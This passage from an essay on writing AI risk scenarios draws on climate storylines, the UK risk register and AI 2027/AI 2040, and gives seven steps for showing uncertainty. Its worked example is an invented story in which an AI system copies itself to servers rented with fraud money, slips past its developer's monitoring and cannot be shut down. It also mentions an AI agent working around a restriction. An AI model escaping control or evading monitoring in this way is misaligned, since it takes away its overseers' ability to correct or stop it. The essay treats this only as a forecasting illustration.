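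Plan D in *AI 2040* could come to be mistaken for the expected outcome, as RCP8.5 was. The AI Futures Project assumes a race will happen if the United States does little to prevent it, and all five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely plan. Yet four of the five put it at 30% or less. A writer can accurately call it the most likely of the listed plans, but calling it "where we are heading" would overstate those odds.

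### Storylines and reasonable worst cases

Some climate scientists deliberately describe events without giving odds. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically consistent course of past or plausible future events. They don't assess its probability in advance, but ask what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

Suppose a city wants to prepare for floods. Climate models disagree about how often a certain type of storm will occur, but physicists know that air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. An engineer can take a storm that flooded the city in the past and estimate that it would bring about 14% more rain in a world 2 °C warmer. She can test the drains against that storm without knowing how often to expect it. Shepherd and colleagues also argue that people respond more readily to risks described as events than to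 risks described as probabilities. They add that an engineer can start from a weak point, such as a pumping station, and work backwards to what would overwhelm it.

AI has no equivalent of the 7% rule. The storm has happened once and its physics is well understood, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Someone writing about AI risk can come closest by starting from a real incident, such as an AI agent working around a restriction, and changing one thing, such as how capable the agent is. The further a story moves from anything that has happened, the more its plausibility depends on the author's judgement, and the more readers need to know how probable the author thinks it is.

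The British government's National Risk Register gives both a scenario and a probability for each risk. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations, and state that it is not a prediction of what is most likely. They then place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They assess that likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over the next two for attacks.

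Officials have to decide what counts as "highly unlikely", and for AI that decision could determine which worst case they choose. An official who trusted the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 might set extinction aside, while one who trusted the experts' 3% might make it the worst case. A single worst case can also narrow planning. British pandemic plans focused mainly on severe influenza, and in 2024 the country's Covid-19 inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios.

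### A procedure for writers

These cases and the experiments on readers suggest seven steps. Experiments directly support giving numbers beside dates and getting readers to consider an alternative. The other steps rest mostly on logic, judgement and what went wrong in particular cases.

1. State the purpose in the opening lines. Readers need to know whether the story is a prediction, an exploration or a recommendation, and whether some parts are exceptions, as the effects are in *AI 2040*. Otherwise they can't tell what would count as a mistake. General disclaimers probably do little to change readers' own estimates, so this step mainly helps people who want to criticise or report the scenario fairly.

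2. Put the general claim before the story, with its probability. "We think there is a 20% chance of this by any route" shows readers that the story is only one route, and that the claim can outlive an error in the plot. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy explain why the distinction matters, but nobody seems to have tested whether the order helps. Since statistics fade from people's beliefs faster than stories do, it makes sense to repeat the claim after the ending.

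3. Give a median and a range beside any date. This includes saying whose they are, what they assume and why the story uses that date, which may be the most likely year, an early case or one author's median. *AI 2040* puts full automation of AI research in 2030 if nobody intervenes, because Thomas Larsen gave roughly even odds of things going at least that fast when the team began writing. Kokotajlo expects it sooner. In experiments, numbers beside a statement helped readers understand it and cost little trust. A range of decades may look like ignorance, though, so the writer should explain where the uncertainty comes from.

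4. Mark which details are load-bearing and which are illustrative. A detail is load-bearing if the general claim would become much less likely without it. In *AI 2027*, the AI's having goals its makers didn't intend is load-bearing, and the biological weapon is illustrative. The Centre for Future Generations has in effect already made such a list, because it built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions with definitions. One asks whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people. The names of the fictional companies, FrontierAI and OmniAI, could change without affecting anything. This step follows from probability theory, but whether readers pay attention to such marks is unknown.

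5. Include a real alternative. It should be believable, about as detailed as the main story, and different on the point that readers are most likely to get wrong. One reader felt that the two endings of *AI 2027* pushed people to pick a side, and wanted a third scenario about a different kind of concern. Convergence Analysis shows how to find one by combining two uncertainties in a grid, for example when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. A story of early AGI that is easy to make safe might reassure readers more than one of late AGI that is hard to make safe, which neither question would reveal alone. Experiments support getting people to explain an alternative for themselves, but reading several finished scenarios often leaves them just as confident. A writer could therefore stop before the second story and ask readers how things might turn out differently. Larsen hopes that other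 people will supply competing scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive.

6. Choose a title that will not mislead people who see nothing else. A bare year is risky, because it can stand for a forecast, an early case or a target. The same applies to the text that appears when people share a link. The preview for *AI 2040* calls it "a detailed forecast and recommendation", in that order, while the page itself begins by denying that it is primarily a prediction. Writers can test a title cheaply by showing it to strangers and asking what the writer expects to happen, and when. The evidence for this step is mainly one well-documented case, *AI 2027*, and a more careful title might have attracted fewer readers.

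7. Date the scenario and log every revision. Forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. A log also helps readers judge the forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys have moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and leaves open whether the experts were learning from progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

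A scenario's change log should include changes of mind as well as corrections. The AI Futures Project keeps a public list of changes to *AI 2040*, and Hamamoto advises anyone quoting its numbers to say which version they used. But in August 2026 the group wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international deal, while in the story the deal comes first. Someone who reads only the story will learn the older advice. If a forecast changes, the log should compare the old median with the new median, and the old most likely year with the new one. Those comparisons would have made it harder for newspapers to report a delay of two or three years as seven.

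### One warning, rewritten

The following versions of a warning are invented, including the figures. They concern an AI system that escapes from its developer's control.

The vague version:

> As AI becomes more capable, there is a serious possibility that companies could lose control of their systems in the next few years, with potentially severe consequences.

The overconfident version, under the title "Escape 2029":

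> On a Tuesday in March 2029, engineers at Meridian, an AI company in San Francisco, notice that their newest system has copied itself to 4,000 rented servers in Singapore. The copies are paying the rent with money from online fraud. By June they have spread to eleven countries, and nobody can shut them all down.

The concrete version with its uncertainty shown, under the title "If an AI Escaped":

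> This story is meant to help governments test their emergency plans. We think there is a 50% chance that by the end of 2033 an AI system will copy itself out of its developer's control and keep running for at least a month. Our 80% interval for the first such escape runs from 2028 to after 2060. We set the story in 2029 because an early escape would leave the least time to prepare, and we give a 20% chance that one happens by the end of that year. In the story, an AI system copies itself in March 2029 to servers it has rented abroad with money from online fraud, and by June nobody can shut down every copy. This depends on AI being able to earn money and rent servers without human help (40% by the end of 2029) and on the developer's monitoring missing the copying (50% if AI can do this). The fraud and the months are illustrations. In our other story, the first escape happens in 2041, after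 cloud companies have started checking who rents their servers. This is version 1, from December 2026.

The vague version could describe a brief fault in a chatbot or the end of human control, and Kent's colleagues took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The story of Meridian is much easier to picture, but readers can't tell whether 2029 is the writer's best guess. They also can't tell that the choice of Tuesday doesn't matter, or that the scenario depends on a failure of monitoring, which the story doesn't mention.

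In the longer version, the probabilities of the two conditions multiply to 20%, which matches the stated chance of an escape by the end of 2029. A critic who thinks monitoring would fail only 10% of the time can use that figure instead of 50% and get 4%. The phrase "a 20% chance of being late enough" still needs work, because a test reader would probably stumble over it. "A 20% chance of an escape by the end of 2029" is plainer and safer to quote.

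This version is longer and has less suspense, because the account of events takes up only two sentences and leaves out the engineers. A writer could put the engineers back, as long as the list of illustrations grew too. The percentages beside the conditions might also make readers underestimate how likely the whole event is, as the percentages beside each type of flea did.

### Adapting it for different readers

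Most members of the public will probably read only one page of a scenario or hear about it from someone else. They need the general claim, one story and a time range in everyday language, such as "perhaps within two years, perhaps not for decades". The conditional probabilities can go in an appendix, although readers who don't see them can't adjust the forecast themselves.

A press release should give journalists a sentence they can copy, with the uncertainty inside the claim, as in "the group gives a 20% chance of an escape by the end of 2029". Most news stories leave out a press release's caveats. An editor can easily delete a separate sentence saying that the date is uncertain, but would have to rewrite this one to remove the 20%. The press release should also say whose estimate it is and give any earlier figure for the same measure.

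Some officials read the long version of a scenario; the American vice-president, JD Vance, read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox. For those who don't, the AI Futures Project added a one-page summary of Plan A in September 2026. It replaces the story with principles, three steps for carrying out the deal and a list of things to do soon. Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that month gave officials a date, a probability and the name of the person responsible for both. His personal guess, Hamamoto reports, was a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

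Officials who have to choose a policy need more than this. They should see several scenarios, including a reasonable worst case with its likelihood. They should also see the probability of each step a scenario depends on, so that they can tell where a policy might prevent the outcome. They also need probabilities for the period in which they can act, as when Toby Ord divided an AGI forecast by presidential term. For an official whose budget ends in 2029, the 20% chance of an escape by then is more useful than the median forecast of 2033.
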